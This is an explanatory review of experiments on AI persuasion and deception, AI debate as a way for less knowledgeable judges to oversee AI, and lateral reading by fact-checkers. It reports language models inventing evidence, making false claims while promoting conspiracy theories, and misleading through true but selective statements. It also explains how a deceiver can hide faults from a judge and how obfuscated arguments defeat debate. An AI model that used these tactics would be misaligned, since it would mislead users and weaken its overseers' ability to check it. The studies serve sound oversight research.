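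In another conversation, Claude argued that Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany, citing historical documents. When the quiz taker asked which ones, Claude replied that the Augustinian monastery in Erfurt had registered him as "Brother Luther" and that he had signed some early letters with that name alone. She could not check this answer without leaving the conversation either. Asking for evidence is a sensible way to expose a persuader who has none to offer, but it is little use against one who can invent it.

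Knowing the answer to one question seemed to help people with others. With each further question, people followed Claude's false arguments about 1.6 percentage points less often, while they followed its true ones about as often as before. People followed Claude 72.6 percent of the time before they had caught it arguing for an answer they were sure was wrong, and 60.5 percent afterwards. They had in effect tested Claude on a subject they knew, as Pescetelli and Yeung's account of trust would predict.

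### Explanations attached to headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, measured CRT scores and separately examined the logic of the arguments. They recruited 1,192 Americans, who each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Half the participants rated news headlines and half rated trivia. After each rating, an AI system labelled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Half of the labels were wrong. With each label, some participants also saw a short explanation that the researchers had generated with GPT-3, an early language model.

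A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, perhaps partly because participants were often right to begin with, so an honest explanation had less to change.

Higher CRT scores did not reliably protect people from wrong labels, with or without an explanation. The estimates for true headlines suggested some protection (0.16 and 0.25 points for each standard deviation on the CRT), while those for false headlines were close to zero and differed in sign. The study used only three CRT puzzles per person, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the headline experiments without AI found a fairly consistent advantage for reflective people, but a confident wrong label seems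 to have added an error that reflection did little to correct.

Danry and colleagues asked participants to rate their own knowledge of each topic but did not test it. People who claimed to know more about a headline made better use of honest labels. They were no better protected than others against deceptive labels, and when a deceptive explanation came with the label, they believed false headlines slightly more (0.18 points). The researchers suggest overconfidence as the reason, but the explanation itself may have made people feel informed, since they rated their knowledge after reading it. Either way, the finding is about how much people think they know. Pennycook and Rand had already found in surveys that people who overclaim their knowledge are more likely to believe false headlines.

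The trivia results differ. Wrong labels again had large effects, but adding explanations had no detectable further effect. People may not need reasons to accept a label on a matter they know and care little about. At least one trivia item was mislabeled, however. The researchers give "The black box in a plane is black" as an example of a true statement and class an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange.

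*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with explanations that were not designed to deceive. The explanations made people follow an AI system's predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

### Why illogical explanations persuaded less

Danry and colleagues also sorted the explanations by logical validity, regardless of whether they were actually true. They called an explanation valid if its being true would guarantee that the label was correct, and invalid otherwise.

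Two of the deceptive explanations show the difference between a valid argument and an invalid one. One headline reported, correctly, that the American news channel Newsmax planned to expand. The deceptive explanation said that Newsmax had no such plans and had recently announced a restructuring to cut its costs and debt. If that were so, the headline would be false, so the explanation is valid, and only someone who knew about Newsmax could reject it. Another headline reported, falsely, that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce. The deceptive explanation supported it with a quotation saying that Hillary Clinton's election would amount to a third Obama term. Even a reader who knows nothing about the Obamas' marriage can see that this has no bearing on a divorce.

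Invalid deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid ones did. This is the study's only result that fits a benefit from reasoning alone, since a reader can notice a missing connection without knowing whether the stated facts are true. The evidence is weak because the difference did not appear reliably for true headlines or trivia, and it rests on 28 headlines with one deceptive explanation each, so a few odd items could have produced it.

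The researchers recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. That should help against careless deception, but a reader who judged by logic alone would also reject many honest explanations. For the Newsmax headline, the deceptive explanation was valid but the honest one was not. The honest explanation was that the channel had vocally supported Trump and had hired his former campaign manager, which doesn't show that it planned to expand.

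### Two kinds of fault

A careful reader can find some faults in an argument for a false conclusion unaided, but only a reader who knows the subject can find others. Suppose an adviser wants to persuade the lawyer that the welds in a stainless steel tank will never rust. The table lists invented examples of faults his argument might contain.

| Fault | Example | What the lawyer needs to find it |
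|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The tank never gets hotter than 60 °C, but a later paragraph has it running overnight at 650 °C | A careful second reading |
| Invalid inference | Stainless steel resists rust, so nothing done to it can make it rust | Attention to what follows from what |
| Irrelevance | The steelmaker also supplies three hospitals | The habit of asking what a reason has to do with the claim |
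| False premise | Carbon and chromium combine only above 1,000 °C | Metallurgy |
| Invented figure | In a ten-year trial, none of 400 welded joints rusted | Knowledge of the trials, or a way to look them up |
| Omitted study | An accurate account of a trial in dry air, with no mention of one in salt water where the welds rusted | Knowledge that the second trial exists |

The boundary between the two kinds is somewhat blurred. Irrelevance can be hard to see without training, as the experiments with irrelevant neuroscience showed, and someone who knows a subject well may follow the text easily enough to notice a contradiction that others miss. Still, the lawyer could find the first three faults by reading more carefully, but not the last three.

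Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, identified eight deceptive strategies in arguments that language models had written about social issues, and tested their effects on 602 people. People who knew little about the topic changed their opinions especially far when a message manipulated information or exploited uncertainty. People with low CRT scores were more susceptible to messages that shifted the topic or framed the issue misleadingly. These results provide some direct evidence that knowledge guards against false content and reflection against bad reasoning, though the fit is rough. However, the study measured opinions on contested issues, so it cannot show that knowledge or reflection made anyone more accurate. Some of the differences may also have arisen by chance, since the study compared eight strategies and several traits.

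Yeo and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud as they read. Some distrusted particular statistics but found the overall story plausible and moved towards believing it anyway, so doubting the details did not help them much.

### Which faults a capable persuader has to leave

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A valid argument for a false conclusion must therefore have at least one false premise. If all the premises are true, the argument is either invalid or meant only to show that the conclusion is probable. So a persuader arguing for a false conclusion must leave a fault in the argument, but can choose whether to put it in the premises or in the reasoning.

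A deceptive writer gains nothing from a contradiction or an irrelevant reason, because it may put off a careful reader and he can remove it without weakening his case. He can fill a gap in the logic by adding the missing premise, even if it is false. Suppose he tells a lawyer that stainless steel resists rust, so the welds will not rust. If she reads carefully, she may object that welding could change the steel. He can then add that welding leaves the steel unchanged. The argument is now valid, and she can no longer raise that objection without help.

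A capable persuader can therefore remove every fault except false premises and omissions, which a reader without domain knowledge cannot see. In the illustrative model, this editing lowers the reader's d. If her d comes entirely from visible faults, it falls to zero, and thinking harder does not help her.

Real persuaders do not always meet this standard. GPT-3 produced enough invalid explanations for Danry and colleagues to include roughly equal numbers of valid and invalid ones, and human persuaders in the quiz experiment used arguments such as the claim that Darwin's ship was called the Terrier after its builder's favourite breed of dog. Newer language models reason much better than GPT-3, so their arguments should contain fewer visible faults, but none of these studies counted them. People who want to deceive may also not bother to fix a careless argument that works well enough.

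*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical person who sees a headline blaming vaccine production for the climate crisis and asks an AI assistant about it. The assistant replies that vaccine makers use two processes, lyophilization and chromatography, that emit greenhouse gases. Vaccine makers do use both, but there is no evidence that the processes cause significant emissions. A reader who looks up the two terms can confirm that they belong to vaccine production, which may make the false conclusion seem better supported.

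### Limiting a persuader to accurate statements

Since readers cannot find these faults, another approach is to stop the persuader from making false statements. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued for. This cut the average rise in belief in the conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6. Arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before.

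The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15 percent of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed and often argued against it. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. In the rest, the model argued for the theory with less success. The published averages imply that belief rose by about 7.8 points in these conversations, since 0.85 × 7.8 − 0.15 × 14.4 gives the overall average rise of roughly 4.5. So a little over half of the reduction came from weaker arguments, and the rest came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. These proportions are approximate, and the model may have been most willing to argue for the theories with the most evidence.

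The model's claims also became more accurate. An AI fact-checker with web access rated the claims supporting each side, and the share it rated false was as follows.

| | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-4o, allowed to invent evidence | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate information | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Most of what the model said in favour of the theories was not false, even though it was allowed to invent evidence. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories still rose by 11.5 points in the second experiment and 5.1 in the third. Costello and colleagues compare this to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Requiring each statement to be accurate rules out false premises and invented figures, but the model can still leave out studies.

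An accurate report can mislead by leaving out evidence. Suppose that ten trials have tested whether a coating prevents rust, and that each has a 70 percent chance of favouring the coating if it works and a 30 percent chance if it does not. Three trials favour it and seven do not, but an adviser accurately reports the three and omits the seven. If the lawyer begins at 50 percent and treats the three as all the evidence, each multiplies her odds by 0.7/0.3. Her odds become (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, and she is 93 percent confident that the coating works. If she had seen all ten trials, her confidence would be about 3 percent.

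A suspicious lawyer could correct for the selection only if she knew how many trials there were. If she knew that there were ten and that the adviser would report three favourable ones whenever he could, she should be only 62 percent confident that the coating works, because at least three of ten trials favour a coating over 99 percent of the time if it works and 62 percent of the time if it does not. If she does not know the number of trials, she cannot discount this adviser without also discounting an honest one who reports the only three trials ever run, because both would give her the same text.

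Limits on an AI's false statements also depend on the model's developer and on the operator who chooses the model. The four models in Costello and colleagues' last experiment ran with their developers' usual safeguards, and all were allowed to invent evidence. When the models argued for the theories, 40.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's claims were false, as were 82.1 percent of Grok 4's and 88.6 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's. GPT-5.2 promoted a theory as instructed in only 21.4 percent of conversations and argued against it in most of the others. Only 3.6 percent of its claims were false, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build such a limit into a capable model, but an operator who wants to mislead people can choose a model without one.

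Correcting people afterward worked well. In the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory were then told that the model might have misled them, and they discussed its false claims with a second model. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The second model had the transcript of the first conversation and the first model's instructions, which showed that the first model was meant to argue for the theory. Outside an experiment, people deceived by an adviser would need someone to tell them they had been misled, and a reason to trust the correction over the original advice.

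## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Costello and colleagues brought in a second model only after the first had misled people, whereas an AI debate uses two systems from the start. They argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

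Researchers who test debate need judges who lack the relevant knowledge, and they usually get them by hiding a text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science fiction stories roughly 5,000 words long. Both debaters had the story, but the judge saw only the question and two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The story stands in for domain knowledge, and because researchers choose who reads it, the experts and non-experts can have the same reasoning ability.

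### One exchange

The debates in Khan and colleagues' study ran for three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, then saw what the other had written. They could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the original wording exactly and as unverified if it did not. The judge's instructions were to trust only verified quotations.

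In an invented story, an engineer called Orlo falsely tells his crew that the ship is out of fuel and must land on a small moon. Two debaters disagree about why he lied. One argues that he wanted to rescue his brother Daniel, who was stranded there. The other argues that he had secretly sold some of the fuel and needed an excuse for the shortage.

In the first round, the debater arguing for the sale quotes the words "he had sold the fuel", and the debater arguing for the rescue quotes what Orlo whispers during the landing, "Hold on, Daniel". The software verifies both quotes, so the judge has little basis for choosing between the debaters. In the second round, the rescue debater quotes the whole sentence that contains the rival's first quote: "Nobody who knew Orlo believed that he had sold the fuel." The rival quotes a line about the tanks being empty since the last port, but the word in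 the story is "full", so the software marks the quote as unverified. In the third round, the rescue debater quotes the line correctly.

The judge now has good reason to choose the rescue without having read the story. The software caught the altered word but accepted the five words taken out of context, because they do appear in the story. Only someone who had read the whole sentence could expose that trick. Checking quotations therefore guards against invented evidence, but the judge also needs an opponent to point out omitted evidence, because a rule requiring accurate statements cannot prevent omissions.

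### From no benefit to a large one

The earliest experiments found that debate did not help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote convincing explanations for a right answer and a wrong one. Other people, who had not read the full text, did no better with the explanations than without them. The writers could not respond to each other, so the team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but that did not help either.

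*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used human debaters, but its judges did benefit. They were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after consultancy, in which they talked to a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time. Mistakes by the honest debater caused 46 percent of the errors in debates, and more skilled debaters should make fewer such mistakes. In consultancy, 52 percent of the errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser should be better at doing. Debate was no longer effective when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report.

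Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. The human judges were 21 paid annotators who had passed a training and test phase.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Single adviser, right half the time | Debate | Judge has the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
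| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |

The accuracy figure for people who had the story comes from an earlier study, and the researchers expected it to be a lower bound. Human judges who read only a short debate reached about the same accuracy. They were at least 75 percent confident on 65 percent of the questions, and they answered 94 percent of those correctly.

Selecting for persuasiveness made AI judges more accurate when two debaters opposed each other but less accurate when one adviser spoke alone. A likely reason is that a more skilled honest debater finds better quotations, and the story contains more good quotations supporting the right answer.

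Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters after each round, which surprised the researchers. Opposing debaters may have already raised the questions a judge would ask, or the judges may not have known what to ask, just as the physicist did not know what chemistry to look up.

The researchers also read every transcript in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In debates, the most common cause was that the honest debater argued weakly, usually because they chose poor quotations. With a single adviser, the most common cause was that the judge failed to get the key quotations from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer.

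### Missing information and missing ability

A judge who has not read a story lacks information, and she can answer most of the questions once she reads it. Giving someone a proof again does not help if she lacks the ability to follow it. People without domain knowledge usually lack both information and ability, which may be why web access helped non-experts so little on GPQA.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate helps with gaps in ability. Weaker AI models, standing in for human judges, decided questions in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images, as well as questions about a hidden text. On every task, debate beat a single adviser with a randomly assigned answer, which is a weak comparison because such an adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Carro and others, in a later paper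 described below, summarise the study's results against a harder comparison, in which the judge answers alone. On tasks without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat the judge alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to create a large gap in ability with human judges. Five people who could not program had to decide which of two outputs a short program would produce. They could see the whole program, so they lacked only the skill to read it. Across two pilots they were right in 16 of 20 debates and in 19 of 20 consultations with a single adviser.

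The researchers concluded that the AI models had been too poor at arguing for wrong answers for the test to be valid, so they did not take the result as evidence against debate. In one example, a program counted the sentences beginning with the word "I" in the text "Hello world", and the correct answer was 0. An adviser arguing for 1 claimed that the program applied an "abstract" logic to the beginnings of sentences, but the judge noticed that the adviser never gave any solid evidence.

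Some of the programs also took more patience than skill to work out. In one, each number is the sum of the three before it, so the sequence runs 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24. A judge who worked out the rule could choose 24 over the wrong answer, 21, and one judge reported solving a problem step by step without help. On such questions, analytic thinking can make up for missing knowledge, as it does on the CRT. On the harder programs in the second pilot, the honest side made more mistakes too.

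Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved AI judges' accuracy on code and logic questions only when the judge was above a certain capability level. Some of the judges that gained nothing did not engage with the critic's reasoning.

### Human judges on health and science

Two recent experiments put people in a position closer to the lawyer's, because the claims concerned real science. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. They gave an opinion, questioned one or two GPT-4o advisers over three rounds,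 and gave an opinion again. The advisers could cite scientific sources.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, and the gain was about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Single advisers talked judges out of 75 percent of the wrong first opinions they contradicted and 51 percent of the correct ones, a truth advantage of 24 points.

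Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debates than with a single adviser. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. With a single adviser they scored 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 percent.

People had heard a great deal about COVID-19, however, and the same judges took part in several sessions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects and gave each person only one question, so it is the closest test so far of a judge without domain knowledge. It covered ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and exascale computers. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between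 two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One pair of statements differed on whether a computer called Frontier became the first public machine, in 2022, to do a billion billion calculations per second or a million billion. The debaters had no hidden text and no software to check quotations.

Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those with a single adviser.

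The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers among 92 people at first and 53 at the end. A group that starts below 50 percent on two-option questions has probably been unlucky, and some of its gain may be a return to average. The final 57.6 percent is also not clearly above guessing, because its rough 95 percent interval runs from 47 to 68 percent.

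Two other groups in the study also read a debate about their question before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, which included about 324 people, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent. The rough interval for the final figure is 53 to 64 percent, if each answer is treated as independent. The pooled gain of about 10 points is the better estimate, and it is good evidence that debate helped.

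The table puts the human results side by side. For Carro and colleagues it uses the pooled figures for debate.

| Experiment | What the judges lacked | Accuracy before or without debate | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | A story | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | A story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| NYU pilots | Programming skill | – | 95% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Research on COVID-19 | 63% | 60% | 70% |
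| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of new technology | 48% | 49% | 59% |

Debate helped much more with stories than with science. In the illustrative model, where guessing is right 50 percent of the time, an accuracy of 88 percent corresponds to settling 76 percent of the questions, and an accuracy of 59 percent to settling only 18 percent.

Even that 18 percent may partly reflect knowledge the judges already had. Each false statement belonged to a broader false story, such as that no one had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the debater had to defend that story. A judge who had briefly forgotten Concorde might remember it when she read the other side's argument. The debate would then only have reminded her of something she knew. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

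Here too, more confident judges were right more often. Of those at least 75 percent sure after a debate, 74 percent were right, compared with 61 percent of all judges in that analysis. Combining group members' judgments helped a little. A simple vote was right 62.5 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3 percent. The simple vote did about as well as expected, since a majority of three independent judges who are each right 59 percent of the time would be right 63 percent of the time. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

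AI judges gained less from debate. Without instructions to hold particular beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance, and that of the small model Gemma fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Most of these models could already answer most of the questions, so debate could add little and could still mislead them.

### Why an opponent can help

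An opposing adviser cancels some of the effect of one-sided persuasion. A judge who cannot check any of the claims is right about 20 percent of the time when she hears only a dishonest adviser as persuasive as the one in Jones and colleagues' experiments. If a second adviser argues the other side, she should go back to guessing and be right 50 percent of the time.

But this cannot explain why debate beat consultancy. In these experiments the single adviser was honest half the time, so a judge who could not settle any question would also average 50 percent in consultancy. Debate must also have increased the share of questions that judges could settle, which is d in the model.

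A debate can help the judge by giving her an easier question to answer. To find out why Orlo lied, she would have to read 5,000 words and keep track of several clues, but she needs to read only one sentence to decide whether "nobody believed that he had sold the fuel" supports the claim that he sold it. The opposing debater has expert knowledge of the story and a reason to search for the sentence that most weakens the claim, and the judge needs only ordinary English to see why it does. She gets the right answer but learns little else about the story.

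Theorists have proposed a version called recursive debate, which repeats this step. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes how the debaters break a complex problem into simpler ones. In principle, they could continue until they reach a disagreement that the judge can settle. For the lawyer, a dispute about whether a tank will rust might narrow to whether the welder's log records a temperature of 650 °C or 60 °C.

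Some of the benefit may arise before anyone replies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models trained to win debates with models trained to persuade a judge as lone advisers. In both cases, judges saw one argument for each answer and no rebuttals, but they were more accurate with the models trained for debate. Judges were also as accurate after one round of debate as after two. Training against an opponent seems to favour arguments that are useful to a judge, even when the opponent never answers them.

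An honest system that is right 90 percent of the time would be more accurate than the human judges in every debate experiment in the table, so the case for debate depends on a real chance that the adviser is arguing for something false.

### When an opponent does not help

Debate is much weaker when the judge cannot check the debaters' claims. Khan and colleagues warn that their results hold only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without the software that verifies it, a debater could invent a version of the story that made the wrong answer right, and a judge who had not read the real story could not tell. The NYU researchers noted that a dishonest adviser could likewise invent a consistent but false account of how the programming language works. Their judges had a search engine but hardly used it, and one searched for a variable name that has meaning only inside that program.

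In mathematics, requiring proofs can partly substitute for checking quotations. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used AI models to judge other models' solutions during training, instructed the judge to count a solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced theorem without proving it. The instructions warned that the solver might cite theorems that do not exist. By raising the judge's threshold for accepting a solution, the rule protects against invented theorems the judge cannot detect, but it also leads the judge to reject sound solutions that cite real advanced theorems without proof.

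Debate also fails when both debaters are wrong. In the experiments, one of the two answers was always right. Elsewhere both may be false, and then the judge will pick a false one however well she judges. Two copies of the same model may also share a false belief, and neither will challenge a premise that both accept.

An honest debater may also know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. The Google DeepMind report describes obfuscated arguments, in which a debater breaks a claim into many smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. If there are 50 smaller claims, an opponent who picks one at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the false one. Otherwise the judge checks the claim and finds that it is true. The opponent can still insist that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could make the same complaint about a correct argument.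 If the judge accepts that complaint, she will reject every long argument, including the correct ones.

The opponent's reply may also take expertise to assess. Suppose the lawyer's adviser quotes a trial in which stainless steel welds did not rust after hours at 650 °C, and his opponent quotes one in which they did. Both quotations are genuine. The opponent explains that the first trial used steel with very little carbon to combine with the chromium. The adviser replies that the steel in her tank has only 0.05 percent carbon. A metallurgist would know that this is too much to be safe, but to the lawyer it sounds like very little. The replies have narrowed the dispute, but she is no closer to being able to judge it.

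According to the DeepMind report, Irving and Askell proposed that debate usefully extends a judge's abilities only if she already meets some minimum level of capability, and that only experiments with people can establish whether human judges meet it. That level presumably varies with the subject. Khan and colleagues' judges were well above it for stories in plain English. Carro and colleagues' judges gained about 10 points on statements about new technology that were short and did not require long chains of reasoning. No experiment here has tested human judges on a dispute like the lawyer's, where the final question is itself technical.

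## Judging the source instead of the claim: historians, students and fact-checkers

A reader who cannot judge a claim, and has no second expert to challenge it, can still ask who is making it and why. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) studied this skill in able people by watching 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students evaluate websites while thinking aloud. Participants could follow links, open new tabs and search the web as they normally would.

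### Three tasks

In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to judge two articles about bullying in schools. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools against programmes that protect particular groups of students, without mentioning that bullies target gay students more often than other students.

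Another task concerned an article on minimumwage.com, which warned that adopting Danish wages would raise food prices and reduce jobs in the United States. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit research organisation, but Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, runs both. In the last task, participants had to find out who paid the million-dollar legal bill of nine students who sued California over teacher tenure. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

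| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment of the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judgment of the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Time before leaving the College's article | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Judgment of minimumwage.com (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Time to find the institute behind it | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Share who traced it to the lobbying firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
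| Answer about the legal bill (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Time to name Welch | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half the historians would not choose between the two, and 60 percent of the students chose the College. The times for leaving the College's article make the historians and students look quicker than they were, because the times exclude the two historians and nine students who never left it.

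One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's article before typing the group's name into Google. He read its Wikipedia entry, which linked to press coverage, and returned to the article after a minute and twenty seconds. This time he noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out" and recognised it as a coded reference to gay students and students of colour. He said he would never have known this from the text alone.

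Wineburg and McGrew call this method lateral reading, because the reader opens new tabs alongside the page to see what others say about its author. The fact-checkers were, however, the slowest group to name Welch, because they looked through the search results before clicking on any and then confirmed the name in a second source. One student took 34 seconds to find what happened to be the correct name on a site that a teachers' union had set up to oppose the lawsuit, and he accepted it without comment.

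### Why close reading failed

Historians routinely ask who wrote a document and why, but most of the ten in this study looked for the answer in the document itself. Seven mentioned the College's list of references as a sign of quality. One thought the article reliable because a doctor had signed it and it cited experts, but she never checked who the College's members were.

The author of a page controls everything a close reader can examine on it. A lobbying group can add an official-looking logo, an abstract and a list of journal articles as easily as a medical society can, so these features are weak evidence of which one wrote the page. If 95 percent of reliable medical sites and 85 percent of deceptive ones list references, finding references multiplies the odds that a site is reliable by only 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1. If newspapers have exposed 40 percent of deceptive groups and wrongly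 accused 1 percent of reliable ones, finding such a report divides the odds by 40. These numbers are invented, but press coverage is stronger evidence than references because the group cannot write it.

The lawyer reading about stainless steel has the same problem when an author has removed every fault she could have noticed from an argument. She cannot tell whether carbon and chromium combine at 650 °C, but by reading laterally she may be able to find out that the author sells welded tanks. In the illustrative model, her d is close to zero for the claim and much higher for the source.

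Judging a source is easier than judging its claim, but it gives only indirect evidence of whether the claim is true, since a lobbying firm can be right about wages and a medical society wrong about bullying. Readers who use lateral reading to work out how far to trust a source still have to decide whether to believe the claim.

Judging the source also takes knowledge. The fact-checkers knew which news outlets were partisan, how websites reach the top of search results, and that nonprofit status does not make an organisation neutral. One historian tried to investigate minimumwage.com by searching for its name, but she typed a space in the middle and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to assessing the site's research. However, this kind of knowledge is useful in subjects as different as paediatrics and labour law, whereas knowledge of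 a field such as metallurgy helps mainly with questions in that field.

The fact-checkers also described the Academy accurately, so they were better at judging which sites to trust, not just more reluctant to trust any site. But this rests on one trustworthy site, and Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that their groups were small and that other sites might have given different results. Two of the ten historians worked much like the fact-checkers. The researchers also chose sites that gave a misleading impression of who was behind them, and leaving the page should help most with sites like these.

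### Teaching lateral reading

Schools and universities often teach students to judge sources with a checklist, such as the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose). *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* contrasts checklists with lateral reading, because a checklist encourages students to keep reading the page they are trying to judge.

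*It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) describes a trial by Wineburg's group with about 500 students at six American high schools. Half had six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading as part of a course on government, and the others had the usual course. The students who took the lessons doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites, but still earned only half the possible points.

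*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, the researchers' summary of the trial, describes a cluster-randomised design, which randomly assigns whole groups of students rather than individuals. Students in the same class share a teacher, so 500 students assigned in groups provide less evidence than 500 assigned individually. In Education Week (2023), the same team reported similar gains elsewhere, including a Canadian study in which seven hours of teaching produced a sixfold increase in students' use of fact-checking techniques such as lateral reading. That figure measures how often students used the techniques, and their accuracy may not have risen as much.

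*Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* provides some evidence on how adults in general judge scientific claims. Participants who read laterally and looked through search results before clicking were more accurate, especially when a post gave little information about its source. A pop-up recommended these techniques, but participants could ignore it, so the link between the advice and the gain in accuracy is indirect. Paying participants for accuracy also helped, even with claims based on technical reports they could hardly follow, perhaps because it made them look harder for outside information.

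### When searching raises belief in false news

Searching the web differs from lateral reading, and it can make misinformation seem more credible. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which Americans judged news articles, most of them within two or three days of publication. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict served as the correct answer.

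In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a random half of the participants to search online before judging. They were 5.7 percentage points (19 percent) more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, which implies a rise from about 30 to 36 percent. In the next three experiments, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again.

| Experiment | Articles | Rise in the share who believed a false article |
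|---|---|---|
| 1 | New, one group told to search | 5.7 points |
| 2 | New, same people before and after searching | 7.1 points |
| 3 | The same articles three to six months later | 6.6 points |
| 4 | New, about COVID-19 | 6.7 points |

In the second experiment, 17.6 percent of participants who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, compared with 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called it true and changed to false.

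Aslett and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", topics on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. A false story often uses distinctive phrases that respectable outlets do not, and low-quality sites copy such stories from one another, so someone who searches for the phrases finds several sites that agree. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what people found on Google, and searching raised belief in false stories mainly among those who got low-quality results. This evidence is correlational, and people who already lean towards a story may word their searches differently. Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality outlets, so some of the effect came from people becoming more willing to believe anything from such sources.

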